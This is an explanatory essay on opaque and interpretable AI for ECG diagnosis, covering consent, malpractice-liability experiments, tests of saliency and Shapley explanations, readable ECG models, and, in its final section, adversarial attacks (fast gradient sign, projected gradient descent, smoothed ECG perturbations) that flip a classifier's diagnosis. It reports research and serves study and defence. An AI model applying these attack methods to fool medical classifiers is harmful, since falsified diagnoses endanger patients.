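They doubt that post-hoc explanation software can do the same work, because the algorithm meant to make a model transparent is itself opaque and needs its own justification. Rudin's readable models avoid this problem because people can follow three rules about age, sex and past offences without a second algorithm.

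A tool that is right most of the time can also be wrong about most of the patients it flags. In ordinary use Viz HCM would be right about nearly everyone, because so few people have the disease, but only about one flag in seven would be true. A doctor who believed a particular flag because the software is reliable overall would therefore usually be wrong. Reliability could be judged separately for flags and for all-clears, but then the doctor would have no justification for believing the flag. Durán and Jongsma treat justified belief as necessary, though not sufficient, for acting on a result. For a screening tool, the belief that matters is about risk. A one-in-seven chance of a serious heart condition may justify an ultrasound scan even though the patient probably doesn't have the condition.

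The comparison with drugs also depends on the models having been tested. Babic and colleagues point out that most AI devices had reached the US market through the 510(k) route, usually without clinical trials. They want regulators to emphasize trials more for at least some higher-risk devices, and London wants trials against standard care before clinical use. Their argument supports models that have passed such trials, and the models on sale may not have done so.

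Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, identify another difference. Aspirin works the same way from one year to the next, but many algorithms change as they receive new data, and even an unchanged one can go out of date. They imagine a model that estimates how severe a patient's cancer is and correctly predicts worse disease in people from one postcode because of a toxic factory there. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the model still predicts worse disease in that postcode, so some patients have unnecessary surgery. This is hard to notice because a patient who never needed the operation looks like one it cured. Véliz and colleagues think that only randomised trials would reveal the overtreatment.

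An ECG network could fail similarly if a hospital bought machines that processed the signal differently, or if its patients differed from those in the training data. Durán and Jongsma themselves note that the reliability of the cancer software Watson for Oncology differed between a New York hospital and one in Copenhagen.

This is partly a difference of degree. Doctors often give drugs to patients who are older or sicker than those in the trials, and a readable model can also go out of date. But someone who saw the postcode among a readable model's rules could ask what it stood for and whether that had changed. An ECG network has no readable rules to inspect, so the hospital has to keep checking its accuracy on local patients. The drug analogy justifies using an opaque model only where someone does these checks.

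### When no reader can see the finding

The worry about uncatchable errors is most serious for findings that a doctor cannot check on the ECG tracing, such as a weakly pumping heart. Explanations also help least with these findings. Highlighting part of an ECG helps a doctor who knows what that part should look like. If cardiologists can't link its shape to weak pumping, they can't judge whether it supports the diagnosis, except in crude cases such as a highlighted patch of noise. A prototype network would have the same drawback, since the doctor could confirm that two heartbeats looked alike without knowing whether the similarity was relevant to the diagnosis.

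Rudin doubts that only opaque models can find hidden patterns. If a pattern is important enough to improve an opaque model's predictions, a readable model might also find it. This may be true of the ECG, and cardiologists could then learn to see the pattern themselves. Until someone builds such a model, the practical alternatives to the opaque one are ordinary ECG reading, which often misses these conditions, and scanning many more people.

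A confirming test helps the doctor more here than an explanation would. When a model flags a patient for a weak heart pump, ultrasound can show whether the flag was right, so doctors can find mistakes among the flagged patients. Mistakes among the others mostly go unnoticed, because nobody has a reason to order a scan after an all-clear. Researchers could count the cases that Viz HCM missed, but only because they already knew which patients were ill. A prediction that someone will develop atrial fibrillation next year is even harder to check, because no test can confirm it today. The doctor then has only the model's record to go on and has to take Durán and Jongsma's approach.

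### Consent and responsibility

Some critics argue that informed consent requires patient and doctor to be able to examine the grounds for a recommendation. They cannot do this with an opaque model, so in these critics' view a patient who accepts its advice has not given fully informed consent. Véliz and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends a course of chemotherapy. The recommendation may include judgements about how much pain is worth bearing for a longer life, and neither patient nor doctor can find out what those judgements are.

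Durán and Jongsma reply that the problem is offering only one option. Software could rank several suitable treatments, with their risks and side effects, and the doctor could discuss what each would mean for the patient without explaining the algorithm. This answers much of the objection, although a ranking can also contain hidden value judgements. The 2025 article *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* argues that people sometimes overestimate the problem, but that physicians should be able to reconstruct which factors were crucial to an output.

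Diagnosis raises the issue less sharply than treatment does, but it still involves value judgements. Somebody chose the score above which the software flags an ECG, and so decided how many missed cases to accept in return for fewer false alarms. Patients may reasonably care about that choice, and a manufacturer can disclose it without explaining how the network works. Most of the English jurors were willing to do without an explanation for stroke diagnosis, but they were voting on what an organisation should use, and a majority cannot consent on behalf of a patient who disagrees.

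Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that if AI surpasses human practitioners in accuracy, practitioners will have a duty to align their verdicts with the AI's, unless something outweighs that duty. Doctors who did so could be unable to discuss the resulting diagnoses with their patients.

A related argument is that if an opaque model makes a mistake, the doctor cannot be responsible, and perhaps nobody is, because people can answer only for judgements whose grounds they can assess. Durán and Jongsma answer that doctors are responsible for their use of MRI scanners, even though they could not fully explain how the scanners work. The parallel is not exact, because a scanner produces an image for a radiologist to interpret, whereas a classifier supplies the interpretation.

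Their better point is that a result does not determine what a doctor should do about it. They describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of infection in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, and another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both are trying to keep the baby safe, and both can answer for the choice without knowing how the algorithm works.

Rudin worries more about the company, which has less reason to be careful because it profits from a model without necessarily being responsible for the quality of individual predictions. But physicians feel ethically, professionally and legally responsible for what happens to patients, as Mansi and Riedl (2025) report in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*.

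### Who gets the blame when doctor and model disagree

To win a malpractice case in the United States or Germany, a patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. US juries commonly decide after hearing experts hired by each side, while German courts appoint their own expert, whose opinion is often decisive. Price, Gerke and Cohen warned in 2019 that doctors who followed unusual AI advice might face more liability, because the law favours standard care.

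Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this on US adults in March 2020. Each participant read one version of a case in which a doctor consults an AI system about chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. The AI recommends either the standard dose or five times as much, the doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the treatment harms the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added German adults and physicians. The average ratings, where higher means less blame, were:

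| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 (1,356) | US adults, repeat (1,202) | German adults (1,358) | German physicians (248) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The article prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

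In every group, doctors who rejected standard advice, departing from both the AI and normal practice, were rated worse than those who accepted it. Contrary to the warning, rejecting the AI's advice gave the doctor no clear protection when it recommended the unusual dose. Among US adults, the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points in the first experiment to 0.71 in the second, though the two used different recruitment panels. Tacconelli and colleagues call accepting and rejecting the unusual dose statistically equivalent, but their test rules out only differences of half a standard deviation or more, so a smaller penalty could still exist.

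Two other experiments involved diagnosis. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which more than 1,300 people judged hypothetical lawsuits, including one against a radiologist who had missed bleeding in the brain. Just over 56% sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they learned how often the AI made mistakes. For example, when both had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's all-clears were wrong cut the share siding with the patient from half to a third.

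The team's follow-up study, published in March 2026 and described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, used a similar case with 282 participants. Nearly 75% found against a radiologist who read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. That fell to 53% if the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the AI's result.

Fear of being sued could therefore make doctors follow a model they doubt. Grayson Baird, who co-wrote both radiology studies, said that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients face anxiety and extra tests as a result. The same fear could also make doctors prefer not to have the software, since missing something that the AI found looks worse than missing it unaided. Opacity would not be the cause of that resistance, and an interpretable model that found the bleed might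 make the radiologist look just as bad.

None of these experiments compared an AI that explained its findings with one that did not, so they cannot show whether opacity adds to liability. It might when the software flags something doctors cannot see, because a cardiologist who ignored a correct flag could not defend the decision by pointing to the tracing. The software's error rates might be a better defence, especially if most of its flags are false. Participants were also asked only about the doctor's conduct, so the experiments do not show how jurors would divide blame between the doctor and a hospital or manufacturer. Real jurors would also hear from competing experts, although most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury.

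## Tests of methods that explain a diagnostic model

A cardiologist who had to justify following or ignoring a flag could do so more easily if the software also showed the reasons for it. Developers have several ways of producing such explanations, and researchers have tested how well they match what the model computes. Atrial fibrillation is a convenient example because a cardiologist knows to look for missing P waves and varying gaps between beats. If a network like the Brazilian one gave such a recording a score of 0.97, a useful explanation would direct the cardiologist to at least one of those signs.

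### Gradients and heat maps

Most saliency maps start from the gradient. The score S depends on 49,152 voltages, and the software calculates how fast S would change if one voltage x_i changed slightly while the rest stayed the same:

E_i = ∂S/∂x_i

It then colours each point of the tracing by the size of E_i. Colour just before the QRS complexes, where a P wave normally appears, would mean that a small bump there would change the score for atrial fibrillation.

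Raw gradients look speckled, so a variant called SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the recording and averages their maps. Gradients also shrink when a score is close to its maximum, because no small change makes much difference there. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the formulas for two common remedies. One, gradient × input, multiplies each gradient by the voltage. The other, integrated gradients, moves in small steps from a baseline recording x̄, such as a flat line, to the real recording x and adds up the gradients on the way:

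IG_i = (x_i − x̄_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x_i dα

The values in the map add up to the full difference in score between the two recordings. But both remedies work poorly for atrial fibrillation. Where the P wave is missing, the voltage is close to zero. Because these methods multiply by the voltage, they assign almost no importance to the wave's absence, even if the network depends on it.

Grad-CAM, probably the best-known heat map, uses the last filtering layer instead of the voltages. If A_k(t) is the output of filter k at position t, the software averages the gradient of S over all positions to get a weight a_k for each filter, and then draws:

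L(t) = max(0, Σ_k a_k A_k(t))

In the Brazilian network, only 16 positions remain at that layer, so each block of the map would cover 256 readings, or 0.64 seconds, which is most of a heartbeat. Grad-CAM could distinguish one beat from another, but not a P wave from the QRS complex beside it. It also could not distinguish between leads, because the first layer has already combined them.

### Shapley values

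Shapley values come from game theory, as a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are features of the recording and the winnings are the score. The credit for feature i is:

φ_i = Σ (over sets T without i) [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] × [v(T + i) − v(T)]

There are n features, and v(T) is the score when the model receives only the features in T. The formula gives the average rise in the score when feature i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features.

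In an example with invented scores, the model uses two features, uneven gaps between beats and missing P waves. It gives a score of 0.10 with neither feature, 0.40 with uneven gaps alone, 0.30 with missing P waves alone and 0.90 with both.

| Order | Credit to uneven gaps | Credit to missing P waves |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps first | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 |
| P waves first | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
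| Average | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The credits add up to 0.80, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.90. Uneven gaps alone raise the score by 0.30, and the other sign alone raises it by 0.20. The remaining 0.30 appears only when both are present. The method splits that remainder equally between the two signs, so a doctor who sees "0.45 for uneven gaps" cannot tell that uneven gaps alone would have produced a score of 0.40.

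Two features require four scores, and each extra feature doubles the number. Cutting the recording into 20 segments would require more than a million, so practical versions such as SHAP use sampling or shortcuts. Somebody must also decide what "without this feature" means, because the software can't simply delete half a second from an ECG. It fills the gap with a flat line, an average or a piece of another recording, and the credits depend on which one it uses.

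### Counterfactuals, prototypes and concepts

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest plausible change to the input that would reverse the model's answer. The software looks for the altered recording x′ that minimises the distance d(x, x′) among plausible recordings with S(x′) below the threshold. *Stacked Ensemble Model With Explainable AI for Early Detection of Heart Disease* gives an example from tabular data, in which a high-risk label would change if the patient's ST depression, a sag in part of the tracing, fell from 1.8 to 0.4 and LDL cholesterol fell by about 30 mg/dL. For the patient with atrial fibrillation, the software might add P waves and even out the gaps between beats until the label disappeared. If adding P waves were enough, the reader would learn that the label had depended on their absence.

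The change must be plausible because the smallest change is often just an adversarial example, from which the reader would learn nothing. Developers therefore use a second network to generate realistic ECGs. *Signal or noise* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026) reports that such networks have begun to produce changes that clinicians recognise, for example in the shape of the T wave, but the explanation is then only as good as the generating network.

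Prototype networks, like the bird classifier described earlier, compare the input with stored examples p_j and add up weighted similarities:

S = Σ_j w_j × similarity(x, p_j)

A doctor reading the ECG would see that a beat resembled one from a past patient with atrial fibrillation. In a concept bottleneck model, a network first estimates concepts that people have named, such as "P wave present", and a simple formula then turns those estimates into the diagnosis. A doctor who saw a P wave that the network had missed could correct the estimate and recalculate. But the developer has to know in advance which concepts matter and needs recordings labelled with each of them.

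### Scrambling the model

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computes, and plausible if it matches what an expert expects. The two are easy to confuse because a reader looking at a saliency map can judge only whether it is plausible.

Adebayo and colleagues devised two tests of faithfulness that need no expert. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the map after each step. This destroys everything the network has learned, so a faithful map should change completely. They tried the test on Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, and on small networks for pictures of digits and clothing. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, gave essentially the same map no matter how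 many layers they randomized, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Integrated gradients and gradient × input fell in between. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after the team had randomized several blocks of layers, but the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the label, no longer had any relation to the original.

For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until accuracy on the training images exceeded 95%. A network can do this only by memorising, and on new images these networks did no better than guessing. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which outlines objects without using any model, produces similar pictures. They also cite attacks that manipulate saliency maps.

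*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of a sanity check depends on the images used. In pictures constructed to contain two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. With a single object on a plain background, almost any map will outline the object, presumably because there is nothing else to outline. An ECG has much the same problem because it consists of a few tall spikes on a nearly flat line.

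Passing the test therefore rules out only the worst failure, a map that does not depend on the model's trained weights. *X-Beat* (2026), for instance, reports that Grad-CAM maps from a trained classifier of ECG images differed from those of an untrained copy. This shows that training affected the maps, but they could still highlight the wrong part of the tracing.

### Locating disease on chest X-rays

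Radiologists can outline many abnormalities, and another kind of test compares their outlines with the areas a method highlights. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven methods with radiologists on ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding to set the standard, and three others outlined it again to show how closely people agree. The team scored the overlap between outlines (the area they share divided by the total area they cover) and the hit rate, which is how often the most highlighted point fell inside the standard outline. They counted only X-rays on which the network had detected the finding.

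Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but on average its overlap was 26.6% worse than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29.4% worse. Its overlap was 76.2% worse than theirs for lung lesions, which can be small, but 56.1% better for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

The network's maps could be inaccurate even when its diagnoses were accurate. For support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the network had an AUC of 0.969. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the finding above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet the most highlighted point fell on the device only 35.7% of the time, compared with over 90% for the radiologists. Low resolution is probably part of the reason. The software stretched each Grad-CAM map, a grid of 14 by 14 cells,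 over an image about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell was about 143 pixels wide.

Saporta and colleagues explain why such results cannot show whether the model, the map or both are at fault. The model may rely on an irrelevant part of the image, which the map shows correctly, or it may rely on the right part while the map is wrong. A doctor who sees colour in the wrong place cannot tell these cases apart, and could reject a correct diagnosis because of a bad map.

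*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* gives another reason not to judge explanation methods by how their maps look. It tested methods by showing the network only the most highlighted parts of a chest X-ray and measuring how far its prediction recovered. Grad-CAM's maps had looked more focused than most, but it scored 0.594, worse than revealing parts at random (0.683).

### Tests on ECGs

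Arends and colleagues conducted the largest ECG evaluation. They used 873,710 median beats from Utrecht and trained ten networks for each of nine diagnoses. The ten networks for each diagnosis differed only in their random starting weights, and their average AUC was above 0.95 for all nine diagnoses. The team then applied 12 explanation methods to recordings from 250 patients held out of training.

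Different types of method produced largely unrelated maps of the same ECG. The same method also produced different maps for networks that did the same job equally well. The correlation between maps from different networks was 0.82 for SmoothGrad, the most consistent method, and 0.29 for the combination of Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation. Even for normal sinus rhythm, the average across methods was only 0.57. A researcher who uses one map to discover how a disease appears on an ECG may therefore be describing something specific to one network. The maps could still be faithful, because the ten networks may have learned ten different ways to reach the same answer.

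The team also scrambled a network for atrial fibrillation layer by layer. Most maps lost all resemblance to the originals, but those from plain gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation kept some. In the last experiment, the team replaced the most highlighted 1% of readings with noisy values interpolated from their neighbours, and repeated this until 30% of the recording had changed. If a map identifies the readings the network uses, replacing them should sharply reduce the network's accuracy. AUC fell to about 0.50 for SmoothGrad and 0.65 for plain gradients, but only to 0.92 for Grad-CAM.

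These results partly overturn the earlier advice. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM had both passed Adebayo and colleagues' tests. On ECGs, Grad-CAM's maps depended on the network's weights but highlighted readings that the network mostly did not need. SmoothGrad found the readings that mattered most, although its maps did not depend entirely on what the network had learned. The replacement test also has weaknesses. Some of the lost accuracy may occur because a heavily altered recording is unlike anything in the training data, and changes scattered over the whole tracing may do more damage than the same number in one block.

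In *Beyond Local Inspection*, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) tested whether maps that assign credit for a network's output to parts of an ECG highlight the parts that readers should inspect according to medical guidelines. They trained one network for each of four conditions on PTB-XL, a public collection of ECGs, and combined the maps from many heartbeats. For ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, the guideline region is the ST segment, a low-amplitude stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave. A random map would put 38.1% of its credit there. LRP-ε, a method that passes the score back through the network layer by layer, put 4.6% there. A variant that uses the sign but not the size of each voltage put 63.8% there for the same network and recordings.

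LRP-ε failed on some conditions, but for right bundle branch block, where readers inspect the tall QRS complex, it put 97.0% of its credit in the correct region. It and several similar methods gave more credit to taller parts of the signal. This tendency was strongest in integrated gradients, with an average correlation of 0.69 between credit and voltage size. Nine of the 13 methods did worse than chance for at least one condition.

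This matters for the junior doctor in the British interviews who had wanted to see why a machine printed "STEMI" above an apparently harmless tracing. LRP-ε assigned the least relevance to the ST segment, the part of the tracing that the "ST" in "STEMI" refers to. Gumpfer and colleagues acknowledge that they measured plausibility, so the sign-based map may not be faithful to the network either. But the two maps of the same network differ so much that at least one must be misleading. The researchers did not test any rhythm diagnosis, so it is unknown whether the same problem would arise with atrial fibrillation.

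Some ECG studies are more favourable. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) cites work in which SHAP and a related method agreed well with the features cardiologists use for conduction abnormalities. In *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification*, removing the most important 20% of features reduced the model's confidence by 42.6%, compared with 12.4% for features chosen at random. This is good evidence that the explanations contained real information. The paper also reports, as a reassuring result, that 61.4% of the credit went to the QRS complex. This is weaker evidence because one of the study's two explanation methods, integrated gradients, tends to favour tall waves whatever the network uses.

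Measured faithfulness may also depend on whether the model is right, so in comparisons that ignore accuracy, a better classifier could easily seem to have better explanations. *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (2026) compared two networks that classified images of heartbeats, one in monochrome and one in colour. With one explanation method, the colour network's median faithfulness score was 0.698 for beats it flagged correctly and −0.092 for those it missed. Its explanations looked more faithful than the monochrome network's largely because it had found 85 of 125 cases, while the monochrome network had found only 23. This advantage disappeared on the 20 beats that both networks classified correctly.

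*Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* cites a systematic review of 45 studies that found the field fragmented and not well enough validated for deployment. The tests published in 2026 give little reason to change that assessment.

### Why a map tells "where" but not "why"

Even a perfectly faithful heat map would not fully explain a prediction. In an example from Arends and colleagues, a map highlights the T wave, but the network might be responding to the wave's height, its shape or the length of the QT interval, which ends with the wave. They propose a scale of explanation from 0 to 5. Level 0 is a bare prediction, such as "Atrial fibrillation: 97%", and heat maps are on level 1. Level 2 shows how changing the ECG would alter the prediction, level 3 names the clinical feature, and levels 4 and 5 give the reasons an expert would.

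Atrial fibrillation shows why a map explaining a network's diagnosis can be hard to interpret. The heartbeats are unevenly spaced, but the map can only colour individual points, not the relation between beats. If a network relied on spacing, its map might highlight every QRS complex. The map might look the same if the network had merely counted the beats. A reader who already suspected atrial fibrillation would probably take either map as confirmation.

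A reader cannot check an explanation by eye when the model detects something the reader cannot see. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* reports that saliency maps for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, the condition that Viz HCM flags, concentrate on the ST segment and T wave. In *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis*, a network distinguished men's ECGs from women's with over 90% accuracy, and its maps highlighted the downward slope of the main spike. Either pattern might be a discovery or a product of the explanation method, and a cardiologist cannot tell which by looking. The tests by Saporta's and Gumpfer's teams required someone to mark the correct region beforehand, which nobody can do here. Researchers can still scramble the model's weights and alter the readings, but those tests give conflicting results about which method to trust.

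### Finding shortcuts

Explanations are much easier to justify as tools for developers. A network may learn a shortcut, a rule that works on the available data but fails when conditions change. A developer who suspects a shortcut can use the map to decide where to look and then run an experiment, so the developer does not need to trust the map.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested networks built like those in several published studies. The X-rays of patients with COVID-19 came from an online collection of 408 images, many of them cropped from scientific papers, while the X-rays of patients without it came from a single US hospital. The networks could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources to predict who had the disease. They performed well on new images from the same sources but lost half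 of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

The team used a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. The resulting maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The team also trained a generative network to turn COVID-negative X-rays into positive ones and back. The network altered the lungs, as it should, but often also added or removed the letters.

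DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the letters between one positive and one negative image. The log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, about a millionfold increase in the estimated odds of disease. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size had far less effect. Moving the shoulders in a COVID-negative X-ray up to its top corners raised the log odds by 6.57. The evidence comes from these experiments, and it would hold even if the maps that prompted them did not accurately show how the model works.

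Testing at another hospital had revealed a problem without identifying its cause. Such testing can also miss a shortcut that works in both places. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from either source, so if more men than women had COVID-19 in both, a network could gain accuracy by detecting sex. They conclude that developers should have to use explanation methods before clinical deployment. This is a reasonable way to find faults, though a model could still have faults that a map did not reveal.

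Some shortcuts affect the whole image, so an explanation map has no specific region to highlight. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, showed that contrast and sharpness, which depend on the X-ray equipment, can serve as shortcuts for COVID-19. A map that highlighted the lungs would look reasonable even if the model were relying on contrast or sharpness. The ECG equivalent might be a machine's filter settings. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* describes newer attempts to influence what a network learns, for instance by training it with records of where radiologists looked.

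### Readable ECG models and their accuracy

The alternative is to make the model readable from the start. Kuznetsov, Moskalenko and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Feature Generation in ECG Using a Variational Autoencoder*, reduced a heartbeat to 25 numbers, many of which they could interpret. FactorECG, a system from University Medical Center Utrecht, applies the idea to diagnosis. One network, the encoder, compresses a median beat x into a short list of factors z, and a second, the decoder, rebuilds the beat from them. Training maximises:

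E[log p(x|z)] − β × KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second penalises factors that stray from a standard bell curve, and a larger β pushes the factors to vary independently of one another. After training on more than 1.1 million beats, the system needed only 21 factors. A user can find out what a factor means by changing it and watching the effect on the rebuilt tracing. One factor follows heart rate almost exactly, and others control the size of the P wave. For standard diagnoses, a weighted sum of the factors gives the score. On a recording of atrial fibrillation, the P-wave factors would show that the wave was missing but not that the gaps between beats were uneven, because a median beat contains no gaps.

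FactorECG seemed almost as accurate as an opaque network. Its average AUC for standard diagnoses was 0.94, compared with 0.96 for the opaque network. The figures were 0.90 and 0.91 for a weak heart pump, and 0.76 and 0.75 for death within a year. FactorECG also exposed a possible shortcut in detecting a weak pump, a condition that people reading an ECG cannot see. One of the important signs it used was a raised ST segment, which suggests that the model was partly detecting heart attacks in progress. Patients having heart attacks are common in a large hospital but rare in the general population, so the model might do worse in screening.

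The comparison between FactorECG and the opaque network had two limitations. To predict weak heart pumping or death, FactorECG fed its readable factors into a large set of decision trees, which is itself hard to follow. The opaque network, like FactorECG, received only median beats, so it could not use any other information in the full ten-second recording.

In *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models*, Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025) measured each of these losses separately. They trained a similar encoder on two collections totalling over three million ECGs and used it to predict age, sex and death within five years in patients from a Boston hospital. Their most readable model, SCAN, also shows how the typical ECG changes with factors such as age.

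| Model | Age: average error in years | Sex: AUC | Death: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque network, 10 seconds | 7.50 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Opaque network, median beat | 7.60 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Opaque network, rebuilt beat | 8.33 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Opaque network, 80 factors | 8.38 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Weighted sum of 80 factors | 10.04 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| SCAN | 10.76 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

For predicting death, reducing the recording to one beat lowered the score by 0.03, and compressing that beat lowered it by another 0.03. Replacing the opaque network with a weighted sum lowered it by 0.05 more. FactorECG's comparison for the same kind of task had left out the loss from using a single beat and had largely avoided the loss from the weighted sum by using decision trees.

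Rudin's claim that a readable model can usually match an opaque one therefore does not hold for this family of ECG models when the task is to extract information that readers cannot see. It may hold for another design that nobody has tried, and a sum of 80 factors is not especially readable anyway. None of the three tasks was a diagnosis that cardiologists make from the tracing. For such diagnoses, FactorECG lost only 0.02 on average, with larger losses for thickened heart muscle and low voltage because the decoder sometimes got the height of the main spike wrong. For atrial fibrillation, a developer does not have to rely on a single beat. Software can measure the gaps between beats directly, and Strodthoff and colleagues found that measurements could outperform raw voltages for rhythm.

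## Attacks that use small changes to the input

The gradient used to colour a saliency map can also guide an attack, because it shows which way to change each voltage to move the network's score. Anyone who can calculate it can search for an adversarial example, and researchers have made such examples for several published ECG networks. A network that copes with ordinary noise can still fail on a smaller change of this kind.

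### Many small pushes in one direction

A hypothetical model reads 3,000 voltages from a ten-second, single-lead ECG recording. It multiplies each voltage by a weight, adds the results to get a score z, and converts z to a confidence with the sigmoid function. Every weight is either +0.0002 or −0.0002 per microvolt. The model gives one recording of atrial fibrillation a score of 3, which is a confidence of 95%.

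Someone now shifts every voltage by 10 microvolts, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. On standard ECG paper that is a tenth of a millimetre. Each shift lowers the score by only 0.002, but all of them push the same way:

3,000 × 0.0002 × 10 = 6

The score falls from 3 to −3, and the confidence in atrial fibrillation falls from 95% to 5%.

Random noise of the same size hardly matters, because about half of the shifts raise the score and half lower it. What remains after they cancel is typically proportional to the square root of their number:

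√3,000 × 0.0002 × 10 ≈ 0.11

That moves the confidence by about half a percentage point. The aligned change is √3,000 (about 55) times as powerful as the random one, and this ratio grows with the length of the input. It would be about 222 for the Brazilian network, which receives 49,152 voltages.

A model can therefore pass any number of tests with random noise and still be easy to fool on purpose. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from dermatology. A network was more than 99% confident that a photographed mole was benign. After an invisible change to the pixels, it was 100% confident that the mole was malignant. Finlayson and colleagues stress that such a change would almost never arise by chance.

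### The gradient method

For small enough changes to its input, a neural network behaves approximately like a weighted sum. If E_i is the gradient of the score with respect to voltage i, then changing each voltage by δ_i changes the score by about Σ E_i δ_i. If no voltage may change by more than ε, the most effective way to raise the score is to change every voltage by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, which raises the score by about ε Σ |E_i|.

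In practice, attackers usually work with L, the penalty that the developers used in training. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step:

x_adv = x + ε × sign(∇L(f(x), y))

Here f(x) is the network's answer for the recording x, and y is the correct label. Training changes the weights to lower the penalty, whereas the attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the recording to raise the penalty.

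The approximation gets worse with distance from the original recording. Projected gradient descent therefore takes many smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one. It also pulls back any voltage that has strayed more than ε from its starting value:

x_next = Clip[x_now + α × sign(∇L(f(x_now), y))]

Both methods are white-box attacks, meaning that the attacker has the network's weights. Keeping the weights secret gives only partial protection. Wiedeman and Wang (2024) note in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* that models trained for the same task often fail on the same altered inputs. An attacker could therefore train a substitute model, find altered inputs that fool it, and try them on the target. This is a black-box attack, and it generally succeeds less often than a white-box attack.

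### Making the change look like an ECG

The standard methods work badly on ECGs because readers can see the changes. Every step is the same size, so neighbouring voltages can jump up and down by the full permitted amount, leaving small square waves that no heart would produce. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) solved this problem in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2020 as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*.

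The team used public data from the 2017 PhysioNet challenge, a competition to detect atrial fibrillation in single-lead recordings. The 8,528 recordings lasted from 9 to about 60 seconds and were labelled as normal rhythm (5,076), atrial fibrillation (758), another rhythm (2,415) or noise (279). The team attacked a 13-layer convolutional network that had won the challenge. The network was trained on 90% of the recordings and classified 88% of the rest correctly.

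Han and colleagues replaced each value of the planned change θ with a weighted average of its neighbours before adding it to the recording:

x_adv = x + (1/5) Σ_j (θ ⊛ K_j)

The symbol ⊛ stands for the averaging, and K_1 to K_5 are bell-shaped sets of weights that span 5 to 19 readings. Smoothing a finished attack might have made it ineffective, so the team searched for the θ that did the most harm after smoothing.

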